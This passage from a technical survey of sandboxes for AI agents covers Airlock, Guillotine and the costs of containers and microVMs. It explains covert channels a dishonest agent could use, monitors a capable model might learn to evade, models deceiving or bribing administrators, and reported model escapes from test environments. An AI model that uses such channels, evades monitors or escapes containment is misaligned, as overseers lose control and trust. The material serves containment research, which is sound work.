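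Airlock's file server is out of reach of an attacker who controls the agent's kernel, unlike OpenShell's Landlock rules, which are inside the sandbox. However, the file server's rules depend on which user account sends a request, and Abdollahi and colleagues point out that the server has only the kernel's report of which account that is. Ana's narrow rules apply to the account that runs the agent, while administrator processes follow broader rules that come with Airlock. A hostile kernel could presumably label its requests as coming from an administrator process and so escape Ana's rules. It still could not reach anything outside the shared folder, so Ana should keep sensitive files out of that folder.

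### A ledger that outlives its author

Airlock's ledger keeps records of the policies in force, each file decision, each connection the agent asked for, and each connection or DNS query that left the supervisor's machine. With both of the last two, a reader can compare what the agent requested with what actually went out. As in Tracekit Box, each record links to the one before, here by containing its hash:

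```
record 1 <- record 2: hash of record 1 <- record 3: hash of record 2
```

This exposes a change to a single record, but an attacker who controls the whole chain could alter record 1 and recompute every later hash. Airlock prevents this by sending its records, normally every two seconds, to the outside ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. When nothing happens, Airlock still sends an entry every ten seconds, so a reader can tell an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped working.

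An entry in the outside ledger can hold only 8 KiB, so in a busy period some records stay on the machine, and the ledger keeps only their count and a hash of the full set. If an attacker later deletes those records, Ana will know that they existed but not what they contained.

The first record in the chain is the attestation token of the supervisor's machine. Airlock ties this token to the key used to write all later records. An outsider can therefore check which software wrote the records and which policy the agent was running under. In an example by Abdollahi and colleagues, a booking website could verify that a request came from an agent running under a known policy.

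Ana has to trust the outside ledger to keep its entries unchanged, and she has to be able to reach it. If the ledger went offline, the agent presumably could not open new encrypted web connections, including those to its model.

### When the agent's kernel falls, and when the supervisor does

| | Attacker controls the agent's VM | Attacker also controls the supervisor's VM |
|---|---|---|
| Network and file rules | Supervisor's VM still enforces them | No longer reliable |
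| Real credentials | Agent can use them only in permitted requests | Attacker can read them |
| Entries already in the outside ledger | Intact | Intact |
| New ledger entries | Reliable | Worthless |

As in OpenShell, an attacker who takes over the broker can only send requests, which the supervisor checks. The supervisor's machine also refuses connections from the agent's machine and makes the necessary connections itself. To get further, the attacker needs a flaw in the software that handles the broker's requests.

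Airlock removes the host from the trusted computing base, but a lot of software remains in it. Abdollahi and colleagues added about 12,600 lines of code across the whole system, only 629 of them in the RMM. The supervisor's machine also runs a complete Linux kernel, OpenShell's supervisor, the file server and the policy engines, all of which belong to the trusted computing base.

If an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine, they get Ana's real token and can ignore her rules. The outside ledger still holds the record of earlier events, including every encrypted web connection the agent opened before the takeover, because each connection had to wait for its receipt. Ana could lose records of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and DNS queries from the last few seconds before the takeover. She may also find it hard to tell when the takeover happened, and so which entries to believe.

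Airlock provides a further protection if the agent reaches the network without going through the supervisor's machine, because the agent still has only placeholders.

In situation (c), the attacker on the host cannot read the token from either machine's memory, but Ana must deliver it safely first. Abdollahi and colleagues intend Airlock for laptops and phones as well as servers, and an attacker who controls a laptop's operating system could record the token as Ana types it. Their threat model assumes a secure route for credentials and policies, which excludes this attack.

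CCA also doesn't protect stored data. An attacker on the host might read the disk or replace it with an older copy. To prevent this, Abdollahi and colleagues tried adding ShieldFS, a file system that encrypts data and detects old copies. Without Airlock, ShieldFS slowed large reads from 112 to 14 megabytes per second because their test board has no hardware for encryption. Adding Airlock made little further difference to reads.

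### Measurements without the real processor

When Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock, they could not get a commercial processor that supported CCA. They checked that the design worked in QEMU, an emulator whose timings are a poor guide to speed on real hardware, and measured its performance on a Radxa Rock 5B+ development board, using software to imitate the missing CCA features. They call the results a "best-effort approximation".

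Suitable hardware may arrive soon. Microsoft describes its Cobalt 200 server processor as implementing CCA, and Microsoft (2026) announced an early-access preview of virtual machines that use it. But Airlock also needs its modified RMM, and cloud customers normally cannot replace a server's firmware, so a provider would have to adopt the changes. A version for AMD or Intel processors would need those companies' cooperation.

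The first tests measured the two devices separately. Every baseline in the table already runs in confidential virtual machines, so the figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

| Test | Baseline | Result with Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two virtual machines | 38.5 µs, with the host passing the signals | 9.9 µs |
| Round trip of a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs, within one virtual machine | 30.9 µs |
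| Round trip of a 256 KB message | 171.8 µs, within one virtual machine | 374.5 µs |
| Bulk transfer through a socket | Within one virtual machine | 51–70% less throughput |
| File reads from memory | Agent's machine has its own disk | Within 1% |
| File writes to memory | Agent's machine has its own disk | No measurable difference |
| Direct reads from disk | Agent's machine has its own disk | 3–6% less throughput |
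| Direct writes to disk, 1 MB each | Agent's machine has its own disk | 10% less throughput |
| Direct writes to disk, 4 KB each | Agent's machine has its own disk | 13% less throughput |
| 4 KB writes, each forced to disk before the next | Agent's machine has its own disk | 35% less throughput and 2.5 times the delay |

The loss of socket throughput should rarely matter for internet traffic, because even the slowest transfer ran at 4.1 gigabits per second and the board's network port can carry only 2.5. The result for forced writes is more relevant to Ana. Databases force writes to avoid losing data in a crash, so a test suite that uses a database could slow down noticeably.

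Abdollahi and colleagues then had OpenClaw carry out 12 tasks from WildClawBench, a benchmark of everyday jobs for personal agents. They ran each task six times with all of OpenShell in one confidential virtual machine, and six times with Airlock. The average time was 7% longer with Airlock, rising from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The agent spent most of that time waiting for its model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Excluding waits for the model and other remote services, the time rose from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, or 33%. Some of this increase came from the agent taking more steps in the Airlock runs, and the increase per step was 28%.

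The ledger brought the average to 95.0 seconds, about 11% above the original time. Nearly all of the time the ledger added came from waiting for receipts, which delayed each new encrypted connection by about a quarter of a second. Recording file accesses took less than a tenth of a second per task.

The comparison may exaggerate Airlock's overhead. The single machine got all three of the board's virtual processors and all 3 GB of its memory, while Airlock gave the agent's machine two processors and 2 GB and left the rest for the supervisor. The split would matter less on a larger computer. Abdollahi and colleagues also expect newer interrupt hardware to reduce the overhead.

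They did not check whether the agent completed its tasks correctly. Their security analysis is a reasoned argument, and they report no attempt to break out of the prototype.

### One virtual machine or two

Omega and Airlock both keep the supervisor's memory away from the host. The difference appears when an agent attacks its supervisor from inside.

In Omega, the hardware boundary lies between privilege levels of one virtual machine. All the agents depend on the same platform at level 1, so an agent that exploited a flaw there could reach the log and every other agent's data. In Airlock, each agent has its own kernel, and an attacker could take over that kernel without endangering the supervisor. If the attacker then broke into the supervisor's virtual machine, they would gain its credentials, but agents with supervisors in other virtual machines would be safe.

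Omega is much cheaper than Airlock for an operator with hundreds of small agents, because Airlock's full separation requires two virtual machines for each agent. Omega also uses AMD hardware that companies can already rent. Because it runs the model inside the protected environment, the agent's prompts stay there. In the Airlock tests, the agent sent its prompts to OpenAI, so the model provider could read them even though the host could not.

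Airlock is a better fit than Omega for Ana's bug-fixing agent, which runs unfamiliar code in a full Linux system. Airlock's prototype also implements the separation its design depends on, though only on substitute hardware, while Omega's prototype leaves out the privilege levels in its design.

### What Airlock does not cover

Like OpenShell and Tracekit Box, Airlock cannot detect a harmful change that Ana's policy permits. If her agent were misled into submitting a harmful fix, the supervisor would still insert the real token and the ledger would record the connection.

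Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, such as tampering with the processor or its memory chips. They do not guarantee protection against denial of service, which the host can cause at any time by giving either virtual machine no processor time.

Some covert channels also remain, which are ways to pass information through something not designed for communication. The agent's machine still hands control to the host when it reads or changes certain device settings, so a dishonest agent could encode data in the values or timing of these accesses. It could also vary its use of shared processor parts, such as caches, while the host observed the effect. On current Arm interrupt hardware, the host can also see that a signal is passing between the two machines, but not what it concerns.

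Abdollahi and colleagues do not measure how much data these channels could carry. An agent that cooperated with a hostile host might be able to use them to leak Ana's private source code, which it needs for its work, but not her token, because it never has the real one.

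## Guillotine: a hypervisor for the model itself

Most agent sandboxes confine the commands that a language model issues, while the model runs on another machine. In Maiti's fleet, for example, the company's virtual machines ran the tools and Amazon's servers ran the model. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a hypervisor that confines the model itself.

Mickens and his co-authors designed Guillotine for future models that match or exceed human reasoning and could cause catastrophic harm, by accident or on purpose. Philosophers and AI researchers had already debated whether people could contain such a system. Mickens and his co-authors believe they are the first to work out what containment would require of processors, memory and devices. Their paper, written for a workshop on new ideas in operating systems, presents a design with no prototype or measurements.

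### The model's machine and the agent's machine

Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into an answer, one token at a time. A program called the inference engine runs it on the provider's servers, where GPUs do most of the arithmetic. The square brackets below mark what each kind of sandbox confines.

```
Tool sandbox:  model -> harness -> [commands and tools] || host
Guillotine:    [model and inference engine] || hypervisor -> harness, tools, users
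```

A tool sandbox can contain a hostile model as long as the model can act only through the commands it issues. But the inference engine is ordinary software that processes everything the model writes, so a flaw in the engine could let the model attack the server it runs on. Ana's sandbox couldn't stop that attack, because it would never pass through her laptop.

Two of Guillotine's authors later studied this danger. In *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical*, Radway, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a proof of concept in which a model could take control of its engine and eventually of the whole machine. They call the work unfinished. In the typical commercial set-up they describe, code written by the model runs in gVisor or Firecracker, but the engine runs in a container. Two popular engines, vLLM and llama.cpp, leave sandboxing to the operator, so a provider may confine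 a model's scripts more strictly than the model itself.

A model that controlled its server might change its own weights (the numbers that training produced) or tamper with the answers that other customers receive. Guillotine addresses this danger on the provider's side. It doesn't protect Ana's laptop from a malicious package, as in situation (b), so she would still need her own sandbox.

### Separate cores and locked code

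Guillotine needs a new kind of processor with model cores that run only the model's program and hypervisor cores that run only the hypervisor. Each type of core has its own memory and caches, and the model cores are not wired to the hypervisor's memory. A model core therefore does not need the second set of page tables that confines an ordinary guest.

The main reason for the separation is side channels. If a malicious model shared a core with the hypervisor, it could use traces the hypervisor leaves in the core's caches and other internal parts to learn how the hypervisor works before trying to escape. Separate cores remove these traces, though the model could presumably still learn something from how long the hypervisor takes to answer a request.

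Control runs only from hypervisor cores to model cores. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory and registers, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. It can also erase leftover state inside the core, where a model might otherwise hide information for its own later use. Guillotine's hypervisor has to be able to read everything, whereas a confidential virtual machine keeps the host from reading the guest.

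The processor also locks the model's code. Memory is divided into small blocks called pages, and a processor runs instructions only from pages marked as executable. Once the hypervisor has loaded the model's program, the model core cannot change the executable pages or create new ones. Mickens and colleagues want to stop a model from rewriting its program to make itself more capable. They expect the lock to add little overhead, because the hardware only has to track where the executable regions begin and end. Apple protects its operating system in a similar way.

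If the program includes an interpreter for a language such as Python, the lock does not stop the interpreter from following new instructions stored as ordinary data. Mickens and colleagues mention protecting the pages that hold the model's weights, which are also data, but a large model keeps most of its weights in the GPU's memory, which the lock on the model core does not cover. According to Radway and colleagues, vLLM also stores GPU programs that it compiles while running. The hypervisor would have to forbid these programs or check each one before it reaches the GPU.

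### One request through a port

A model core can reach only its own memory and a region it shares with the hypervisor cores. For anything else, it needs a *port*, which is permission to use one particular device. Suppose the inference engine has received a prompt from Ana's agent and needs the GPU to compute the next token.

1. The hypervisor has already granted the model a port for one GPU. The port corresponds to an address in the shared memory.
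2. The engine writes its request in the shared memory, including which computation it wants and where to find the input.
3. It then writes to the port's address, which sends an interrupt, a signal that demands attention, to a hypervisor core. The hardware limits the rate of these signals so that the model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor.
4. The hypervisor core examines the request and can log it. If the request is acceptable, the hypervisor core passes it to the GPU.
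5. The hypervisor core puts the result in the shared memory and signals the model core.

Guillotine does not let the model send commands directly to the GPU or any other device. Many virtual machines do have direct access to devices, through passthrough or through SR-IOV, a feature that lets one physical device act as several so that each guest can have its own. Direct access is faster because the hypervisor does not handle individual requests, but this also prevents the hypervisor from seeing, stopping or recording what the model asks the device to do. An IOMMU could still restrict which memory the device accesses, but it would not give the hypervisor control over those requests.

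Network requests take the same route. The hypervisor encrypts its connections and presents a certificate that identifies it as a Guillotine hypervisor, which warns the other side that it may be dealing with a dangerous model. It also refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors, to keep models from improving each other. Mickens and colleagues do not explain how this rule would work for a model so large that it runs on several servers, which have to exchange data constantly.

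The hypervisor can be small because it does not have to emulate devices for the guest or divide processor time between several guests. Mickens and colleagues want developers to verify it formally, as others have done with the seL4 and mC2 systems, to prove that it is free of buffer overflows and certain other faults. If the hypervisor detects an error in its own operation, it shuts down the whole system.

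A later paper, *Containment Verification* (2026), describes a verified layer between an AI system and the outside world. The proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions, so it holds however the model behaves. But it assumes that the AI can affect the world only through that layer, and it leaves the kernel and hardware below unverified. Guillotine's ports could make that assumption true if the new processor worked as designed.

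### From standard operation to destruction

If the software and hardware fail, Guillotine falls back on physical measures. It has six isolation levels.

| Level | What happens | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1, standard | The model can use its ports, under the hypervisor's supervision | Not needed |
| 2, probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or logs more | Lift the restrictions |
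| 3, severed | The hypervisor closes all ports but keeps the model cores on for inspection | Reopen the ports |
| 4, offline | All cores lose power, and switches disconnect the power and network cables | Reconnect and restart |
| 5, decapitation | As level 4, but the switches damage the cables | Replace the cables by hand |
| 6, immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the cores, cables, cooling and other equipment | Not possible |

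Level 3 lets administrators investigate by giving the model simulated inputs and studying its memory. Level 5 presumably makes it harder for someone the model has tricked to restore the connection quickly.

A separate machine called the control console manages the levels. The hypervisor can request a stricter level but can never loosen one. The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular heartbeat signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. This protects against an attacker who cuts the connection to the console, but an ordinary fault in that connection would also interrupt the service.

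### Five votes to loosen, three to tighten

Seven administrators share control of the console. At least five must agree to loosen the isolation, while three can tighten it. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys, enforces the five-administrator threshold.

The voting thresholds are meant to keep the model isolated even if it has deceived, bribed or threatened some of the administrators. If it corrupts four, they are one vote short of loosening the isolation, and the three honest administrators have just enough votes to tighten it. If it corrupts a fifth, the corrupted group can loosen the isolation, and the two remaining honest administrators cannot tighten it. The detector could still raise an alarm and trigger a stricter isolation level, but the five could vote to reverse it unless the change had destroyed the equipment.

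Both protections fail at the same point because of how the numbers fit together. With *c* corrupted administrators, the conditions for safety are:

```
corrupted group cannot loosen:    c < 5       so c ≤ 4
honest group can still tighten:   7 - c ≥ 3   so c ≤ 4
```

The rule favours safety over keeping the service available, and the price appears with only three corrupted administrators.

| Corrupted administrators | Can they loosen alone? | Can the honest ones tighten? | Can the corrupted ones tighten alone? | Can the honest ones loosen? |
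|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3–4 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5–7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Three corrupted administrators could take the model offline, and the four honest ones could not bring it back. The rule, as Mickens and colleagues state it, applies to every stricter level, so three people could also order the destruction of the equipment. A higher threshold for levels 5 and 6 would reduce that danger, but it would then take fewer corrupted administrators to block a necessary destruction order.

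The calculation also treats the administrators' decisions as independent. If all seven work for one company and rely on the same reports, a single convincing lie might persuade five of them.

### A legal duty to use it

None of this helps if a company runs its most dangerous model on ordinary servers. Mickens and colleagues therefore add a "policy hypervisor", a set of laws that would specify how to build a Guillotine system and require developers to use one for any model that poses a systemic risk. The EU's AI Act already includes this category.

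Mickens and colleagues propose several ways to check compliance. Before the console loads a model, attestation confirms that the processor and hypervisor are genuine, and regulators could use their own computers to request the same evidence from a running system. The AI Act already obliges developers to give the European Commission documentation and source code on request, and regulators could tell from the code whether the model's program was written for Guillotine's ports. Inspectors would also visit to check the tamper-resistant enclosures and kill switches, and to look for added hardware, since a model might persuade a technician to install some. Mickens and colleagues compare these visits to inspections under nuclear arms treaties.

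A "safe harbour" clause would give companies an incentive to cooperate by reducing their legal liability if they had followed best practice and their model caused harm anyway.

Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, values the proposal for its technical enforcement, which many AI safety policies lack. But attestation covers only the machine being checked, so a company could pass every check on one system and run a copy of the model elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses hardware that could attest who is running what, where and how much. Such hardware would help close this gap if chip makers built it into enough AI chips.

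Regulators may get some evidence from existing hardware. The AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies test AI systems before selling them. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype built for this purpose with Intel's confidential virtual machines and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. The prototype checks each of an agent's actions against a list drawn up from the user's prompt and gives regulators a signed record without showing them the model's weights. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time. However, the prototype defends against prompt injection and uses openly available models from trusted sources, so it does not address the threat Guillotine is designed for, a malicious model.

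### A trusted detector that nobody has specified

Guillotine's trusted computing base includes the new processor, the hypervisor, the physical safeguards and a *misbehaviour detector*. The administrators are partly trusted, as the voting rule reflects. Mickens and colleagues do not list GPUs separately, although a GPU holds the weights and could presumably do damage if its software were compromised.

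The detector uses the hypervisor's observations to decide whether the model is behaving maliciously. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and leave the definition of "rogue" behaviour to others, but they sketch two approaches. One screens the model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. The other monitors the model's internal values as it computes an answer, and changes them or stops the computation if they resemble a known danger. Guillotine supports both because the hypervisor can read the model's memory and all its traffic.

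The rest of the design depends heavily on the detector. At the standard level, the model can send any output that its ports allow, so the hypervisor would let a harmful message through unless the detector recognised it. Mickens and colleagues also start from the observation that nobody can reliably explain a large model's reasoning, which makes a detector based on the model's internal values harder to trust.

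*Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) gives some idea of how difficult detection is. It describes a tool-call checker that runs in the kernel of an experimental operating system, where an agent cannot switch it off. On a set of 101 requests, 37 of them dangerous, the checker had an F1 score of 0.79, where 1 would mean catching every dangerous request and blocking no harmless ones. Without the language model that judges each request, the checker had only fixed rules, and its score fell to 0.36.

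*The 2026 Singapore Consensus* warns that monitors may also become less reliable if developers use their verdicts to train the model, presumably because the model learns to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour. It adds that a model's written reasoning does not always show how the model reached its decision, so a detector that relies on that reasoning can be wrong.

Edera, whose Xen-based hypervisor competes with Firecracker, discussed Guillotine in its staff reading group. Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* objects that every new kind of model might need a different detector, which would undermine Guillotine's claim to be a general containment system. Mickens and colleagues agree that the best detectors are specific to a model. Their best reply is that an operator can replace the detector without changing the cores, ports or kill switches, and that three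 administrators can tighten the isolation without waiting for an alarm. But somebody still has to notice the problem, and a capable model would have a strong incentive to make its behaviour look normal.

### Is a new processor worth building?

Designing a processor is slow and expensive, and chip makers would need a reason to build one for such a specialised use. Mickens and colleagues answer that their processor would be simpler than existing ones in some ways, because a model core needs neither a second set of memory tables nor a special mode for hypervisors. Edera, which sells hypervisors for AI workloads and so has an interest in the subject, considers this simplification the paper's most valuable idea. Its approval is still somewhat credible because it is sceptical of most of the proposal.

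A simpler processor would be easier to check, but someone would still have to pay for a separate production line. Providers can already get part of the benefit without one. AWS, for example, keeps different customers' virtual machines off each other's cores, which removes many of the same side channels. The tester whom Schneier quoted said that even support for a display gives an agent more to attack. That is a good argument for removing features, but it does not show that existing processors are inadequate.

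Radway and colleagues, who also wrote the Guillotine paper, have since advised providers to put every component that serves an untrusted model in a virtual machine, or at the very least the inference engine. This is easier than adopting Guillotine because providers could do it without waiting for new hardware.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also proposes special hardware, an auditable processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and check how people use the chip. The processor would verify compliance with rules about computing rather than confine a model, but the design involves the same tradeoff between strong security and early deployment. The paper's options range from software changes to custom chips, whereas Guillotine has no version for existing processors.

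### The cost of watching every GPU request

Edera also warns that sending all GPU traffic through hypervisor cores could create a serious bottleneck, and points out that the paper does not discuss it. The delay depends on how often the engine sends requests to the GPU. Suppose producing a token takes 20 milliseconds and requires 200 requests, and routing each request through the hypervisor adds 10 microseconds, about as long as a signal and reply between two virtual machines took in Airlock. This would add 2 milliseconds per token, or 10%. If the engine could combine the work into a single request, the delay would be negligible.

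The best reply to the objection is therefore to send fewer, larger requests. Mickens and colleagues allow a port to use a shared queue, which could help. But their example leaves out inspection time, which grows with the size of the request. A big model also runs on several GPUs that exchange large amounts of data, and they do not establish whether that traffic would pass through the hypervisor. Without a prototype, nobody knows whether the overhead would be closer to 1% or to a level that made the model too slow to sell.

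### When pulling the plug is too late

Edera compares cutting cables and flooding data centres to science fiction, and doubts whether a threat model that calls for such measures is realistic. In the Harvard Gazette interview *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Mickens said that people had made the same criticism of his group's work as recently as the year before. He was speaking after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' servers. These incidents make attempted escapes a practical concern, but they do not show that anyone needs to destroy a data centre. The first four levels would probably be enough for most emergencies.

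Even disconnecting a data centre may harm people who have nothing to do with the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that other important computing may depend on the same building, and recommends keeping such computing away from AI chips. An operator could also disconnect only the servers that run the model.

Physical measures work only while the model is in a known place. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers a rogue system that has spread to a few data centres, which people could find and shut down. It also considers one with many copies on home computers or hijacked machines, which might be impossible to track down. Burning the original data centre would not stop those copies. The kill switches are useful only if the detector or the administrators act before the model has copied itself elsewhere.

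Some AI chips will also end up in places where no inspector can check the switches. For these, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would stop essential operations unless it received up-to-date authorisation. This would extend control beyond supervised data centres, but it would not work on chips already in use.

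### Agents that use permitted channels

An agent today can do a lot of harm without escaping. Edera's examples are an agent that can change code on GitHub or manage a company's servers, and a perfectly isolated model that writes a convincing email. In these cases, the model's influence comes from the access people have given it and their willingness to believe it.

Mickens and colleagues can answer that all such traffic passes through a port, where the hypervisor can record it and probation can restrict it. The records would help an investigation, but stopping the harm in time again depends on the detector. In one of the escapes that OpenAI disclosed, according to Radway and colleagues, the models found an unknown flaw in a package server they were allowed to contact and used it to reach the internet. Under Guillotine, the traffic to that server would have gone through a permitted port, and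 the detector would have had to distinguish the attack from ordinary package requests.

Guillotine would do little to prevent the theft of Ana's token. If a planted instruction misled her agent, the model would send an ordinary request to run a command, and the provider's hypervisor would have no basis for detecting that the command exposed a secret on her laptop. Her own supervisor would still have to protect the token.

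## What each kind of isolation costs to run

Nobody can measure Guillotine's overhead until someone builds it, but containers, gVisor and microVMs already run agents every day. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) advises anyone comparing such systems to use identical hardware, give each system the same processors and memory, and record the software versions, because many small settings change the result. Two tests from 2025 and 2026 ran several systems on one machine, but the testers in both cases were developing a rival product.

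### Two tests, each on one machine

*Goldilocks Isolation*, a benchmark by the vendor Edera, used a server with eight processor cores and 16 GB of memory. The start-up and calculation figures for Docker and gVisor below come from tests on ordinary Linux.

| Test | Docker | gVisor | Kata Containers | Firecracker | Edera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a container | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 1.91 s | 2.42 s | 1.12 s |
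| Calculations per second | 368 | 367 | 367 | 184 | 360 |
| Time to build a Linux kernel (Docker = 1) | 1 | 1.7–2.6 | 1.6–2.2 | Did not run | 1.05 |

Two of the build figures are ranges because Edera reports only that its build was 59% faster than gVisor's and 52% faster than Kata's, and "faster" could mean a higher speed or a shorter time. Either way, gVisor's result is far worse than the 5 to 10% estimated earlier from Maiti's file-reading figures. A kernel build resembles a coding agent's builds, so for an operator whose agents compile code all day, this result is more relevant than the one for calculations.

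Kata's slow build is surprising, because Kata and Firecracker both created new processes faster than Docker. File access presumably slowed the build. Edera attributes Firecracker's poor score for calculations to a set-up that made poor use of its four processors, so the score is weak evidence about Firecracker itself. Edera ranks its own product above Kata on calculations in its summary, although Kata is slightly ahead in its table. The 740 milliseconds that Edera adds to Docker's start-up time is the difference from Docker running on Edera's hypervisor. The difference from Docker on ordinary Linux is 550 milliseconds.

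*Nanvix* (2026), which presents a new operating system for short cloud programs, measured the time from requesting a small web program to receiving its first reply. It left out Docker and used an unconfined process as the baseline.

| Test | Process | gVisor | Firecracker, new boot | Firecracker, from a snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply, typical | 3.3 ms | 161 ms | 1,055 ms | 69 ms |
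| First reply, slowest 1% (at least) | 19 ms | 1,186 ms | 1,098 ms | 84 ms |
| Later replies, typical | 0.12 ms | 0.39 ms | 0.24 ms | Not reported |

gVisor usually started much faster than a newly booted Firecracker machine, but about one start in a hundred took longer than a second. Once both were running, Firecracker replied faster. Snapshots did very well partly because every request used the same program and could therefore use the same snapshot.

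Firecracker's reported start-up time is under 125 milliseconds on its own website, about one second in the *Nanvix* test and 2.4 seconds in Edera's. The first figure covers only the boot of the virtual machine, the second adds the network and the program, and the third also adds the software that manages containers. The hardware differed too, so the 161 milliseconds for gVisor in the *Nanvix* test isn't comparable with the 2.4 seconds for Firecracker in Edera's.

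Other programs running on the same host can change which kind of isolation slows a program least. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one memory-heavy program for 80 minutes and started another beside it every ten minutes, up to seven. The first program slowed down in an ordinary container and in gVisor because the programs were competing for the same lock in the host kernel's memory allocator. It didn't slow down in Firecracker because the guest kernel reused memory the host had already allocated to it.

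### Memory for a thousand agents

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 coding agents at once, each with its harness in its own Firecracker microVM. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of Claude Code on programming tasks in containers. The harness used about 185 MB while waiting for the model. Tests and installations pushed memory as high as 2 to 4 GB, usually for only a second or two.

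The calculation below uses the harness figure from Zheng and colleagues and the figure of about 5 MB for the monitor from Firecracker's website. It assumes that each guest kernel uses 50 MB and that 5% of the agents are using an extra 2 GB at any moment.

| Use of memory | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Firecracker monitors | 1,000 × 5 MB | 5 GB |
| Guest kernels | 1,000 × 50 MB | 50 GB |
| Idle harnesses | 1,000 × 185 MB | 185 GB |
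| Tools at work | 50 × 2 GB | 100 GB |
| Total | | 340 GB |

The total is only a rough estimate because its inputs come from different tests. The monitors account for less than 2% of it. Using containers would eliminate the monitors and the guest kernels, saving 55 GB, or about 16% of the total.

This assumes that the host gets the memory back when a tool finishes. With a container it does, because the host kernel frees the memory itself. With a microVM, *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) found that the host keeps holding memory the guest no longer uses. If every agent had used its extra 2 GB once and the host had recovered none of it, the total would be 2,240 GB. Firecracker guests can report free memory to the host, but a freed page often lies in the same large block as one still in use, which makes the block hard to reclaim.

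Wu and colleagues changed the guest kernel and Firecracker so that each tool gets its own region of memory, which the host can discard as a whole. Across six tasks, this reduced the memory held over time by 34% to 45%, depending on the harness, and made the harness take 1% to 5% longer. Operators adopting it would have to maintain a modified kernel.

The cautious alternative is to reserve 4 GB for every agent, or 4,000 GB in all. Cloud operators often *oversubscribe* instead, promising guests more memory than the machine has because most guests are idle. *TideSand* (2026) describes several systems that do this for agents between tool calls. If too many agents need memory at once, the host may have to kill one, and Zheng and colleagues point out that a killed agent loses everything it has worked out so far.

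A virtual machine adds proportionally more memory when the agent is lighter. The containers in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) used about 200 MB each at their peak, so the assumed 55 MB for a monitor and guest kernel would add more than a quarter. Processor time is less of a problem, since the agents Zheng and colleagues measured used 8% to 13% of one core on average. Running 1,000 of them would need the equivalent of roughly 76 to 132 cores.

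### When start-up time matters

Start-up time hardly matters if each agent keeps its microVM for a whole task. The typical task in Zheng and colleagues' study took eight minutes, so a one-second boot adds 0.2%. Starting all 1,000 microVMs on one host would take only about seven seconds at Firecracker's advertised rate.

The result changes if every command gets a new sandbox. The next table compares the typical start-up times from the *Nanvix* test with Maiti's range for a model's reply time, 0.5 to 3 seconds.

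| New sandbox for each command | Added to a 3-second reply | Added to a 0.5-second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Firecracker, from a snapshot | 2% | 14% |
| gVisor | 5% | 32% |
| Firecracker, new boot | 35% | 211% |

A new boot for every command is therefore a poor choice, and faster models make it worse. A snapshot is tolerable in most cases.

Overhead also matters less when an agent spends a larger share of its time waiting for its model. Model calls took over 70% of the time in Abdollahi and colleagues' tests of Airlock with everyday tasks, but 40% to 45% in Zheng and colleagues' programming tasks.

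Start-up took much of the rest, 31% to 48% of the total, even though these agents ran in containers. Most of the delay came from Podman adjusting file ownership in each image. The images averaged 3.5 GB, and those for 111 tasks filled 456 GB. Switching between containers and microVMs, whether for security or speed, would not have solved this problem.

One remedy is to share an image across tasks. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* used a single 1.1 GB image for all its tasks, though a coding agent often needs packages specific to its project. *Readie* (2026) instead keeps snapshots with commonly used packages and data already in memory, chosen by learning from past use. In a test on 15,000 scripts, this shortened start-up and total running time.

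### Patches, debugging and hardware

When an operator patches the host kernel and restarts the machine, every container on it gets the fix. MicroVMs also have guest kernels, and a snapshot preserves the old guest kernel until someone builds a new snapshot. An outdated guest kernel matters most where it enforces rules, such as OpenShell's file restrictions.

Sandbox products can also take time to adopt fixes. *AI Code Sandboxes* examined five products in May 2026 and found that the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public. The products then took from zero to more than 471 days to include newer versions. The self-hosted version of E2B, a sandbox service built on Firecracker, had not changed its default Firecracker version for 399 days. An operator should therefore ask a supplier how often it updates the isolation software, because a hypervisor's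 fixes protect the operator only once the product includes them.

Debugging gets harder as the boundary gets stronger. *AI Code Sandboxes* ran a small data-analysis script 100 times in each product and recorded system calls from the host. It recorded about 908,000 calls for the container product and 17,000 for the one based on Firecracker, because the guest kernel handled the script's calls where the host's tools could not record them. To find out why a build failed, an engineer has to put diagnostic tools inside the guest. Anthropic had the same problem when its customers' security software could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine.

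The choice of sandbox is narrower still for agents that need a graphics processor (GPU). Firecracker leaves out GPU support partly to save memory and start-up time, according to *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026). An operator with some GPU work may therefore have to maintain a second kind of sandbox. gVisor can provide GPU access on a rented machine. Perot and Chen used one with eight NVIDIA GPUs for their demonstration, though they admit that their particular arrangement makes no practical sense.

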